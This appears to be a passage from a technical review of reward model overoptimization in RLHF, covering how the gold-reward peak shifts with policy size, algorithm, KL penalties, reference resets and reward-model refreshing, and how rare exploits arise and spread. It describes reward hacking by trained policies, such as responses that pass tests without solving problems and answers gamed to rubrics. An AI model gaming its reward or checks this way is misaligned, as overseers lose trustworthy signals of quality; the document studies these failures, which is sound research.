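The largest policy in these comparisons with a measured peak in gold reward has 8 billion parameters. The policies with 32 and 200 billion parameters provide evidence about undeserved credit and benchmark gains, but not about where gold reward peaks. Frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, but the largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion in 2020, about 22 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter policy. A trillion-parameter model would be 125 times as large as that policy. Reaching that size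 from 8 billion takes about seven doublings, while the sweep from 0.6 to 8 billion covers fewer than four.

In the thinking-judge result, doubling the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters moved the peak from step 320 to step 130, a factor of about 2.5. Seven more doublings at the same rate would put the peak at a quarter of a step, which is absurd. The trend must slow down at some larger size, but two data points aren't enough to determine where.

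A frontier developer would also be unlikely to train a trillion-parameter policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge. Enlarging the judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters moved the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak from step 320 to the end of the run, so a larger judge might offset the effect of a larger policy. Raychev and colleagues changed the size of only one model at a time, so it is still unknown whether the peak stays in place when both grow together.

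## Do the curves depend on the training algorithm and its settings?

A frontier training run differs from the 2022 experiments in its algorithm and most of its settings, as well as its size and length. A different training recipe might reach the same policies at a higher KL, which would move the peak in gold reward without changing its height. It might also produce different policies, which would change the height too.

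### Best-of-n against PPO

Gao and colleagues optimized the same policy against the same proxies with PPO and best-of-n. Both the rise and the fall in gold reward took far more KL with PPO than with best-of-n.

Best-of-n raises the average proxy reward almost as much as any method could at the same KL. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, no policy with a KL of 5.9 nats can raise the average by more than 3.4 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000, which has that KL, raises it by 3.2. Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before, so its KL cannot exceed log n.

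PPO has no such limit, because each update starts from the previous policy. If the policy learns to give the same 50-token answer every time, and the reference policy gave each of those tokens a probability of one half, the KL is about 35 nats, even if many other answers were just as good. PPO also changes weights that all prompts share, so an update that helps with one prompt can alter the responses to others without improving them.

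PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, but they still differ. At first, PPO needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. Later, it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues don't explain either difference. PPO's peak may be higher because best-of-n keeps any response that the proxy happens to overrate, while PPO mostly learns from errors that recur across many responses.

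The PPO gold-reward curve has a different shape and a higher peak than the best-of-n curve, so no conversion between the two KL scales can turn one into the other. If PPO only used KL less efficiently, its curve would be the best-of-n parabola stretched along the distance axis, which would still be a parabola with the same height.

Two reinforcement learning recipes could still differ only by a stretch. Suppose the second needs s times the distance to reach the same policy quality. Replacing d with d/s in the logarithmic formula gives another logarithmic formula, with new constants:

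α′ = (α + β log s) / s

β′ = β / s

With α = 3, β = 1 and s = 2, the new coefficients are about 1.85 and 0.5. Both curves have the same peak gold reward, but the KL at the peak rises from 55 nats to 218. Two recipes can therefore have very different coefficients and still produce equally good policies.

Even the ranking of best-of-n and PPO may depend on the task. Hou and colleagues used the same reward models for both methods and scored the results on mathematics, science and coding questions. PPO's gains were much smaller than best-of-n's. However, best-of-n draws many responses to every test question, while the PPO-trained policy gives only one. The comparison also does not show where either method would peak.

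### The KL penalty

If proxy reward grows as cd, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the KL penalty has coefficient λ, the policy maximizes cd − λd², which is largest at d = c/(2λ). Halving λ should therefore double the d at which training settles and quadruple the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. Gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier along the same curve, like stopping an unpenalized run early. If this holds generally, α and β do not depend on the penalty, and a penalty can't give a developer a better policy than early stopping can.

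The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, but it didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. If the penalty had raised proxy reward by discouraging changes that don't affect the reward, gold reward should have improved as well.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The experiments mostly used PPO's default settings, and the paper says other settings might produce different trends. PPO's implicit penalty on moving away from a recent policy also seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the reason is unclear.

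Raychev and colleagues trained with DPO on an answer-only judge's verdicts, varied the strength of the constraint by a factor of 50, and got the highest gold rating with the weakest constraint. Over the same part of the records, the rating peaked at 1,122 with a coefficient of 0.002 and at 357 with a coefficient of 0.1. With that gap, the gold judge would prefer a story from the weakly constrained policy to one from the strongly constrained policy about 99% of the time. The peak rating did not always fall as the coefficient rose, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

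This result is compatible with the early-stopping account. If every run was still on the rising side of a single curve, the least constrained run would have gone furthest along it and scored highest. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so a weak constraint might still do worse in a longer run.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence against the early-stopping account in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the trained policies against reference answers. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate, so a penalty that only imitates early stopping should have made no difference.

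| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty raised the win rate at all three sizes, by 4 to 9 points. Ackermann and colleagues tuned its strength for each size, which gave it some advantage over training with no penalty. They also used a different algorithm, with one update per batch of responses, so they had no equivalent of PPO's implicit penalty. An explicit penalty may help more when nothing else limits how far the policy moves.

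### PPO against GRPO

Unlike PPO, GRPO does not train an extra network to predict rewards. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with both algorithms, using two sizes of reward model and either 4 or 16 responses per prompt. GRPO was less stable than PPO, so they had to shrink its negative rewards.

In all four comparisons, PPO's and GRPO's average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points. With the larger reward model and 16 responses, for example, PPO scored 53.6 and GRPO 53.9, up from 50.7 before training. But the GRPO policy moved much further from the initial policy in KL and wrote much longer responses.

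A stretched curve would produce similar scores at different KLs. If GRPO needed twice the distance that PPO does, a GRPO policy at 218 nats would be at its peak, but a curve fitted to PPO, with its peak at 55 nats, would put that policy well past the peak, with only 61% of the peak gain. Some of the extra KL may come from the longer responses.

These benchmarks are only a rough substitute for gold reward. They mostly test whether an answer is correct, so they could miss a decline in the qualities that a reward model is supposed to measure in ordinary conversation. Researchers would need to measure gold reward on both sides of each peak to find out whether the two algorithms' curves differ only by a stretch.

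### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Resetting the reference policy changes what the reported KL measures and can also change the gold reward a policy reaches. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Their gold reward model was Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter model that also labeled the data for the smaller proxies. The table gives the share of summaries that Skywork preferred to reference summaries.

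| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four policies and made almost no difference for the fourth. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained without them. The reset runs took many more gradient steps, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

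A weaker penalty alone does not explain the gain from resets, although i stages with resets, each optimized exactly, should end at the same policy as one stage with a penalty i times weaker. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and none matched resets on a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial policy. Dividing the penalty by i at each stage while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed penalty, but not as well as resets. The policy's gold reward therefore depends on the path training takes, even when the theoretical endpoint is the same.

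Their explanation is that resets lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. If the proxy gives a very high score to one response and much lower scores to others that mean nearly the same thing, the high score is probably a mistake. Near such a peak, small changes in the policy's weights change the reward a lot, so the gradient tends to be large. In a run with the smaller Pythia model, the gradient grew at the start of each stage as the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and the proxy agreed better with the gold reward model on the policy's current responses.

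Extra steps after the reward had stopped rising therefore seem to have made the proxy more reliable, and the scaling formulas leave out this effect. Longer stages between resets generally helped.

Gradient regularization aims for the same effect directly. The algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two to steer the update away from changes that would make the gradient larger. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization gave the highest win rate at every size, without any KL penalty. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new reward models, gradient regularization had the clearest advantage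 with the less accurate ones, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

The supporting theory assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true quality. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong over a broad, flat region, and that their method might then lead the policy toward the error.

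Whether a KL penalty helps can also depend on the source of the reward. The same researchers trained models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check the answers. With the program, a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With the judge, it raised accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2% for the same policy and from 1.9% to 55.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The researchers did not tune the penalty for these tasks, so better settings might have changed the result with the program.

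### Learning rate, batch size, clipping and sampling

Learning rate and batch size affect how much of a policy's movement is noise. Suppose each update has a useful part that always points in the same direction and a random part that depends on the responses in that batch. Over the run, the useful parts add up and the random parts partly cancel. For the same total useful movement, the KL from the random parts is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If noise accounts for half of a policy's KL, doubling the batch size removes a quarter of the total KL. A high learning rate or a small batch should therefore stretch the gold-reward curve toward larger KL.

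Ackermann and colleagues varied the learning rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm but reported final win rates rather than gold-reward curves. They chose a higher rate for gradient regularization than for the other methods, so the best learning rate depends on the rest of the training setup.

PPO uses clipping to limit how much each batch of responses can change the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% in response to a good score. A token with a probability of 50% can reach 60% before it is clipped, while one with a probability of 0.1% can reach only 0.12%. Tighter clipping slows the growth of KL, and it could also delay a rare exploit more than a common improvement. That would change how gold reward relates to KL, as well as how many steps a run needs. Gao and colleagues recorded how often PPO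 clipped updates but did not report curves for different clipping limits.

The number of samples per prompt affects how strongly training reinforces rare responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of N scores higher than the others, which all score the same, its normalized reward is √(N − 1), or about 1.7 in a group of 4 and 3.9 in a group of 16. A larger group is also more likely to include a very rare response, but averaging over the group gives each response proportionally less weight. These two effects roughly cancel, so the expected push toward a very rare high-scoring response is proportional to √(N − 1) and more than doubles when N rises from 4 to 16. The stronger push helps if the response is excellent but does harm if it is an exploit.

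Hou and colleagues also normalized rewards in this way for PPO, and compared 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples per prompt. The training reward rose faster with more samples. Most reasoning benchmarks improved, mainly between 1 and 4 samples, but chat quality on AlignBench dropped significantly at 16. Overoptimization could explain that drop, but a benchmark score at the end of training cannot confirm this. The batch size also grew with the number of samples, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

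Reusing samples saves computation, but later updates train on responses from an older policy. Hou and colleagues made eight updates per batch of responses, so the last update used responses from a policy seven updates old. The current policy may already have changed its behavior on those prompts, and further updates can push it too far in the same direction. If so, it would need a larger KL divergence to achieve the same gain. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this problem by making only one update per batch. Neither group varied the amount of reuse, so we can't determine its effect on the curve by comparing their results.

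### Refreshing the reward model

All the changes so far leave the reward model as it was. The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for k rounds, each with a new reward model, also gives the benefit of replacing it. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k gives the total for all rounds. A single round over the same distance would gain d(α − β log d), so refreshing the reward model adds

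β d log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, a third round adds another 0.41βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which means that each new reward model works as well for its starting policy as the first one did. It also assumes that distances add up, which holds if every round moves the policy in the same direction. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on how KL grew during their single-round runs, and they left testing both assumptions to future work.

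Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the comparisons. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

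In the most successful version, every round restarted from the initial policy and used a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL, although a little overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

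More data explains only part of that improvement. The researchers also trained each reward model on the latest comparisons alone, which kept the amount of data constant. This still prevented the collapse at high KL, so comparisons of the current policy's responses seem to help even without more data. Adding the older comparisons gave a higher gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The smaller gains in later rounds don't confirm the formula's prediction of declining gains, because that prediction assumes a fixed distance divided among the rounds, and Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same number of steps. If each round had covered the same distance and continued from the previous round's policy, the formula would predict equal gains. When every round restarts from the initial policy, the distances don't accumulate, so the improvement has to come from a better reward model,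 which means that α and β changed.

The version closest to the formula, in which each round continued from the previous policy, did worst. The policy overoptimized in the first and second rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, though the formula with constant α and β predicts that a new reward model would let even an overoptimized policy improve quickly. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied. That would also lower α, because the limit on the gain per unit of distance, √2 σ for normal rewards, shrinks when a policy's answers are nearly identical.

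The researchers also tried starting each round from weights partway between those of the previous round's starting and final policies. Gold reward then improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover. The approach worked considerably better with proxies of 160 million parameters.

The formula's prediction for many short rounds could still hold, because each round in these results ran well past the peak. A developer following the formula would replace the reward model earlier, while the policy was still improving and its responses were still varied. That schedule would be a fairer test of whether α and β stay constant.

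### Using old coefficients with a new recipe

The stretch idea is appealing because a developer could estimate s without gold labels. If a new recipe needs twice the distance to reach the same proxy reward, s is 2, and the KL at the peak should be four times as large. This estimate would work if gold reward depended only on proxy reward, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues found when they compared PPO with best-of-n.

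Their own KL-penalty experiment is a counterexample. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL but did not move the gold-reward curve. The method would have predicted a shift. If a penalty raised proxy reward by 20% at every distance, for example, the method would give s = 1/1.2 and predict that the peak moves to a KL about 31% lower. KL predicted gold reward better in that comparison, but proxy reward predicted it better when the algorithm changed. A developer with a new recipe can't know in advance which of the two will be more reliable.

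Resets are another problem because they raised gold reward higher than any of the tested fixed penalties did. No value of s can reproduce that increase, since s stretches a curve without changing its height.

Coefficients fitted under one recipe can't be used to set a KL limit under another. A developer can still use the old curve as a first guess, but has to refit α and β with gold measurements from the new recipe. Two measurements at different distances determine both coefficients, and checking the formula takes at least one more. If the recipe changes during the run, earlier measurements may no longer apply.

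## What happens when the policy outgrows the gold reward model?

Most gold-reward curves so far depend on a gold reward model, which is itself a neural network trained on a limited set of preferences. Its scores are most reliable for responses like those in its training data. A long run moves the policy away from such responses, and a strong policy may write answers that the gold reward model can't score accurately. The measured curve can then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

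*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true reward, a bias and random noise. The same decomposition works for a gold reward model. Averaging over many responses removes the noise but not the bias, so a smooth gold-reward curve can still be wrong. A constant bias is harmless, as it is in a proxy, because the curve's peak moves only if the bias changes as the policy changes.

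### Three ways to lose track of quality

The gold reward model may not give better answers higher scores. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. A policy starts at 60% accuracy, and every question it gets right is one the gold model also gets right. Its measured score is 80%, because the two also agree on the 20% of questions they both get wrong. When the policy reaches 80% accuracy, it matches the gold model on every question and scores 100%. If it then learns to answer half of the questions the gold model gets wrong, its accuracy rises to 90% but its measured score falls to 90%. The measured score therefore peaks and declines even though the policy's accuracy rises throughout.

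Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge ranks policies in exactly the wrong order once every policy correctly answers all the questions the judge does. But when they used Llama-3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on a multiple-choice test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A policy that overtakes its judge during training would therefore improve more than the judge's scores show.

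This failure is probably limited in the standard experiment. The proxy learns from the gold reward model's labels, so it gives the policy little reason to acquire skills that the gold model doesn't reward. The failure also seems unlikely to explain the decline in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained policies against a judge that checks answers against a list of criteria. In its medical experiment, the proxy score kept rising to 72%, but the gold score peaked near step 240 at only 31.2%, so it still had plenty of room to rise. The risk is greater if the policy is already better than the gold reward model when training starts, or if its reward comes from another source, such as a program. Overoptimization would then look worse than it is, so the synthetic method would no longer give a lower bound.

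The gold reward model may also share the proxy's errors. Proxies usually learn from the gold model's labels and often belong to the same model family. Gao and colleagues listed the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Models from different developers also share errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

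Shared instructions can have the same effect as shared training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three frontier models compared answers from a medical policy before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the criteria used in training, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it was not. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded things an answer should contain, and very little penalized errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower on accuracy, relevance and conciseness. A gold score based on the same criteria would have counted the change as an improvement.

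Finally, the policy may reach responses that both reward models score too highly because neither was trained on anything like them. People can be fooled in this way too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Comparing the gold reward model with human judgments of ordinary responses can reveal shared errors, but it can't reveal this failure, which begins only when the policy reaches the unfamiliar responses.

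### How far a bias moves the peak

If distance x and gain are scaled so that the true best-of-n curve peaks at x = 1 with a gain of 1, the curve is 2x − x². Suppose the gold reward model overstates the gain by 0.5x, an error proportional to distance. The measured curve is then 2.5x − x², which peaks at x = 1.25 with a gain of 1.56. Since KL grows with the square of distance, a developer relying on the measured curve would overstate both the safe KL and the achievable gain by 56%.

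All quantities are relative to the true peak. The true gain at x = 1.25 is 0.94, so stopping there loses only 6% of the possible improvement. Other errors in the table lead to larger losses.

| True curve | Error in gold reward | Measured peak (x) | KL at measured peak | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | +0.5x | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Parabola | −0.5x | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
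| Parabola | +0.5x² | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | +0.5x | 1.65 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.82 |

The third row describes a gold reward model that shares half of the proxy's error. If the proxy reward keeps growing at its initial rate, as 2x, it overstates the true gain by x², so the gold reward model overstates it by 0.5x². This error is as large as the first row's at the true peak, but it grows faster afterwards. By the time the measured curve peaks, the policy is no better than before training. If the gold reward model shared all of the proxy's error, the measured curve would never peak.

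A good fit would not reveal an error of 0.5x, because adding a multiple of the distance x to either scaling formula changes only α. The formula therefore fits the biased measurements exactly as well as it fits the true rewards.

### Where the margin is thin

Researchers usually make the gold reward model larger than the policy and the proxy, hoping this makes it harder to exploit. The table compares the sizes of these models in some of the main studies. The last column gives the ratio of the gold reward model's size to that of the largest policy.

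| Study | Policy | Proxy | Gold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | 1.2B, 6B | 3M to 3B | 6B | 1 |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) | 1B to 6.9B | The policy's own log-probabilities | GPT-4 | Unknown |
| Wolf and colleagues (2025) | 410M | 70M, 160M | 7B | 17 |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 7B to 32B | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown |
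| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) | 4B, not trained | 0.6B to 4B | 70B | 18 |
| Raychev and colleagues (2026) | 0.6B to 8B | 0.6B to 14B | 32B | 4 |

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model five times the size of the policy, the same ratio as in most of the 2022 runs. In the remaining 2022 run, the policy had 6 billion parameters, as many as the gold reward model. The finding that policy size hardly affects the KL at the peak comes from comparing this policy with the smaller one. The gold reward model had the least advantage over the policy in this run, though its scores may still have been accurate, since judging an answer may be easier than writing one.

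The 70-billion-parameter gold reward model has the widest margin, but it scored only responses from an untrained reference policy, not the unfamiliar ones that a long training run can produce.

Parameter counts are also a crude guide to ability. Newer models are more capable at the same size, so a ratio of 4 may correspond to a different gap in ability in each row.

### Checks on a 32-billion-parameter gold judge

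Raychev and colleagues report three checks on whether their gold judge's ratings can be trusted. The judge agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on 1,000 held-out pairs of Reddit stories. Votes are an indirect measure of quality, and people wrote all of these stories, so the result doesn't show how well the judge rates stories written by a trained policy.

Even if 79% agreement held for the policies' stories, small differences in rating would remain uncertain. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with this level of agreement can misstate a win rate by up to 21 percentage points. To be sure that one policy is better than another, the gold judge would have to prefer its stories more than 71% of the time, a lead of about 156 Elo points. Only two of the eight differences between answer-only and thinking judges are that large. The 302-point drop in the 4-billion-parameter thinking run is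 also large enough, since it implies an 85% win rate for the peak policy over the final one and therefore a true rate of at least 64%. This worst case assumes that the judge's errors all favor the same policy, which would be unusual on ordinary stories but is more plausible after training against a related proxy.

A second check looked at the stories themselves. When the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge can't penalize this repetition because it compares only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt. Each story might still be good by itself, but a reader of many would probably find them repetitive. Researchers could test whether the line itself raised the score by removing it and having the judge rate the stories again.

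In the last check, another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from policies trained with answer-only judges against stories from policies trained with thinking judges, taking each policy at its highest gold rating. The gold judge had favored the answer-only side. The Qwen3 judge preferred that side in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%). It did so in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

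Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it doesn't establish which side is better. But the gold judge's leads of 135 and 269 Elo points in the two settings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80. The second judge's preference was much weaker. Part of the difference may be luck, since choosing each policy's highest rating tends to select ratings inflated by noise. The low ends of the gold judge's intervals imply win rates of 57% and 68%, which the second judge's results don't exclude.

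The second judge belongs to the same family as the gold judge, followed different instructions and gave only one verdict per pair. More importantly for the scaling laws, it compared only stories from the policies' peaks, so there is still no independent check on whether quality fell afterward.

The researchers also suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models when they evaluate unfamiliar stories. If so, the answer-only gold judge and the answer-only proxies might agree because they share these preferences. The researchers propose measuring how often the gold judge agrees with its original 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agreed more often on late stories, the gold judge's training on human votes would be losing its influence. Human readers would still have to determine whether quality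 had fallen.

### A larger gold reward model

For small policies, the simplest remedy is a larger gold reward model. This helps less with a frontier policy, which is usually the developer's most capable model or close to it. Keeping the 2022 ratio of five gold reward model parameters per policy parameter would require a 5-trillion-parameter gold reward model for a trillion-parameter policy. A developer with such a model would want to train it as a policy, since it would be the new frontier model. Using a smaller policy restores the size gap, but the result then has to be extrapolated to the frontier again.

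A gold reward model can have advantages other than size. It could use reference answers, search tools or much more computation per response than the policy has. These would help most with factual questions and least with matters of taste, which have no reference answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a diagnostic that needs no stronger model. The policy writes answers after being given the list of criteria, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the list. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. However, it only measures progress toward the criteria, so it would miss the decline that appeared when the panel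 judged answers without them.

### Several gold reward models

Using several gold reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs. If each model also misjudges half of the pairs the other gets wrong, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing their judgments misses half of each model's errors.

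Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the two have no publicly stated link. More accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could undermine juries of models. The panel's reversal on medical answers suggests that it could help to vary the instructions as well as the models.

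If several gold reward models agree that a policy is still improving, their agreement is weak evidence that it is. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one of the models is wrong, and a developer can send the disputed responses to human judges.

### Periodic human labels

Human labels can correct a gold reward model without replacing it. Researchers score many responses with the model, have people judge a small random sample of them, and add the average difference between the human and model scores to the model's average score for all the responses. This removes the bias, and the large number of model scores reduces the noise.

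The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the human and model scores. With unlimited model scores, the best correction makes each human label as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor is at most 2 when scores are simply right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the policy. For example, estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 3 points takes about 280 human comparisons. A gold judge that the policy has outgrown could reduce that to about 140 at best. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

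Developers also have to repeat the correction as the policy changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a calibration may not hold equally well for two different models, and each saved version of the policy counts as a different model here. In the toy example, suppose a developer measures the gold reward model's error once, at x = 0.5, and finds that the model overstates the gain by 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from the whole curve lowers it but leaves the peak at x = 1.25. Correcting the peak's position requires human labels at several distances, including some beyond the measured peak. Human labels are expensive, and they don't help with responses that fool both people and the gold reward model.

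### Outcomes that a program can check

On some tasks, a program can supply the gold reward by checking responses against an answer key, while a learned model supplies the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues used this setup when they trained policies against a judge on school math problems. An answer key doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves, and it shares no training data with the proxy. These properties make an answer key the best available gold standard for a policy that no existing model can reliably judge.

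The program has to measure what the developer cares about. Code can pass unit tests and still be unreadable or fail on untested inputs, and an answer check doesn't evaluate the explanation. The peak may also depend on the task, because a judge's errors about arithmetic probably differ from its errors about style. A curve measured on math problems may therefore not show where quality would peak in creative writing or general conversation.

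## Does gold reward fall gradually, or when the policy finds an exploit?

The fitted formulas all describe a smooth decline. This is a reasonable description when the reward model has thousands of small errors, such as a slight preference for long answers, a confident tone or certain phrases. The policy exploits these errors a little more with each update, and the gold-reward curve bends downward. A developer who has measured the start of the bend may be able to predict the rest.

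Gold reward could also fall because of a single exploit. Suppose a coding policy earns its reward by passing tests, and one very rare kind of response passes them without solving the problem. Until the policy produces such a response, the exploit has no effect on training and gold reward can keep rising. After that, reinforcement can make the exploit dominant within tens of steps. This is one form of the phase change that Gao and colleagues warned might break their trends, and it could not be predicted from earlier measurements of gold reward.

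### The wait for a rare exploit

Suppose the exploit has a probability of one in ten million per response, and each training step uses 4,096 responses. On average, the exploit first appears after 10,000,000 / 4,096, or about 2,400 steps. A 200-step pilot run draws 819,200 responses, which contain 0.082 exploits on average. The pilot therefore has a 1 − e^(−0.082), or about 8%, chance of containing at least one.

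| Probability per response | Expected wait | Chance of appearing in 200 steps | Chance of appearing in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 steps | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 240 steps | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2,400 steps | 8% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 million | 24,000 steps | 0.8% | 34% |

The pilot finds the common exploits, and neither run is likely to find the very rarest. The danger comes from exploits of intermediate rarity, which the pilot usually misses and the full run usually finds. Repeating the pilot with new random seeds helps only because it samples more responses. Ten 200-step pilots together have a 56% chance of finding the one-in-ten-million exploit, the same as a single 2,000-step run in which the exploit's probability stays constant.

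A pilot without any exploits therefore provides limited reassurance. If none appear in 819,200 responses, the combined rate of all exploits could still be up to about 3.7 per million responses, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a 10,000-step run would contain about 150 exploits. This bound also assumes that someone would recognize an exploit in the pilot's responses.

The probability of an exploit can change before the policy first produces it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a flawed checker, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behavior, though the exploits were of a different kind. Reinforcing one exploit can evidently make others more likely, so the policy would find them sooner. Learning to solve problems honestly can make an exploit less likely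 if it replaces the sort of response that leads to it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended coding runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and found no significant change in hacking.

The average probability also hides differences between prompts. If an exploit works on only one prompt in a thousand, and the policy samples it there with a probability of one in ten thousand, its average probability is one in ten million. The policy will never find it in a pilot that leaves out those prompts, however long the pilot runs.

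### From one sample to half of all responses

Sampling an exploit once does not guarantee that it will spread. How strongly training reinforces it depends on the other responses to the same prompt. If a share f of the responses in a GRPO group earn full reward and the rest earn nothing, each successful response has a normalized reward of

√((1 − f) / f)

An exploit that is the only success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, as noted earlier. If eight honest responses also succeed, its advantage falls to 0.88, and if all the others succeed, it falls to zero. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

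Suppose each sampled exploit multiplies its own probability by m. The second wait is then 1/m as long as the first, the third is 1/m² as long, and so on. The expected time until the exploit appears in nearly every batch is about

2,400 × (1 + 1/m + 1/m² + …) = 2,400 × m / (m − 1)

This is about 2,700 steps for m = 10, 4,800 for m = 2, and 26,000 for m = 1.1, so a weakly reinforced exploit might never take over in a realistic run. The calculation also assumes that the policy keeps each gain until the next sample, but updates on other responses could undo it.

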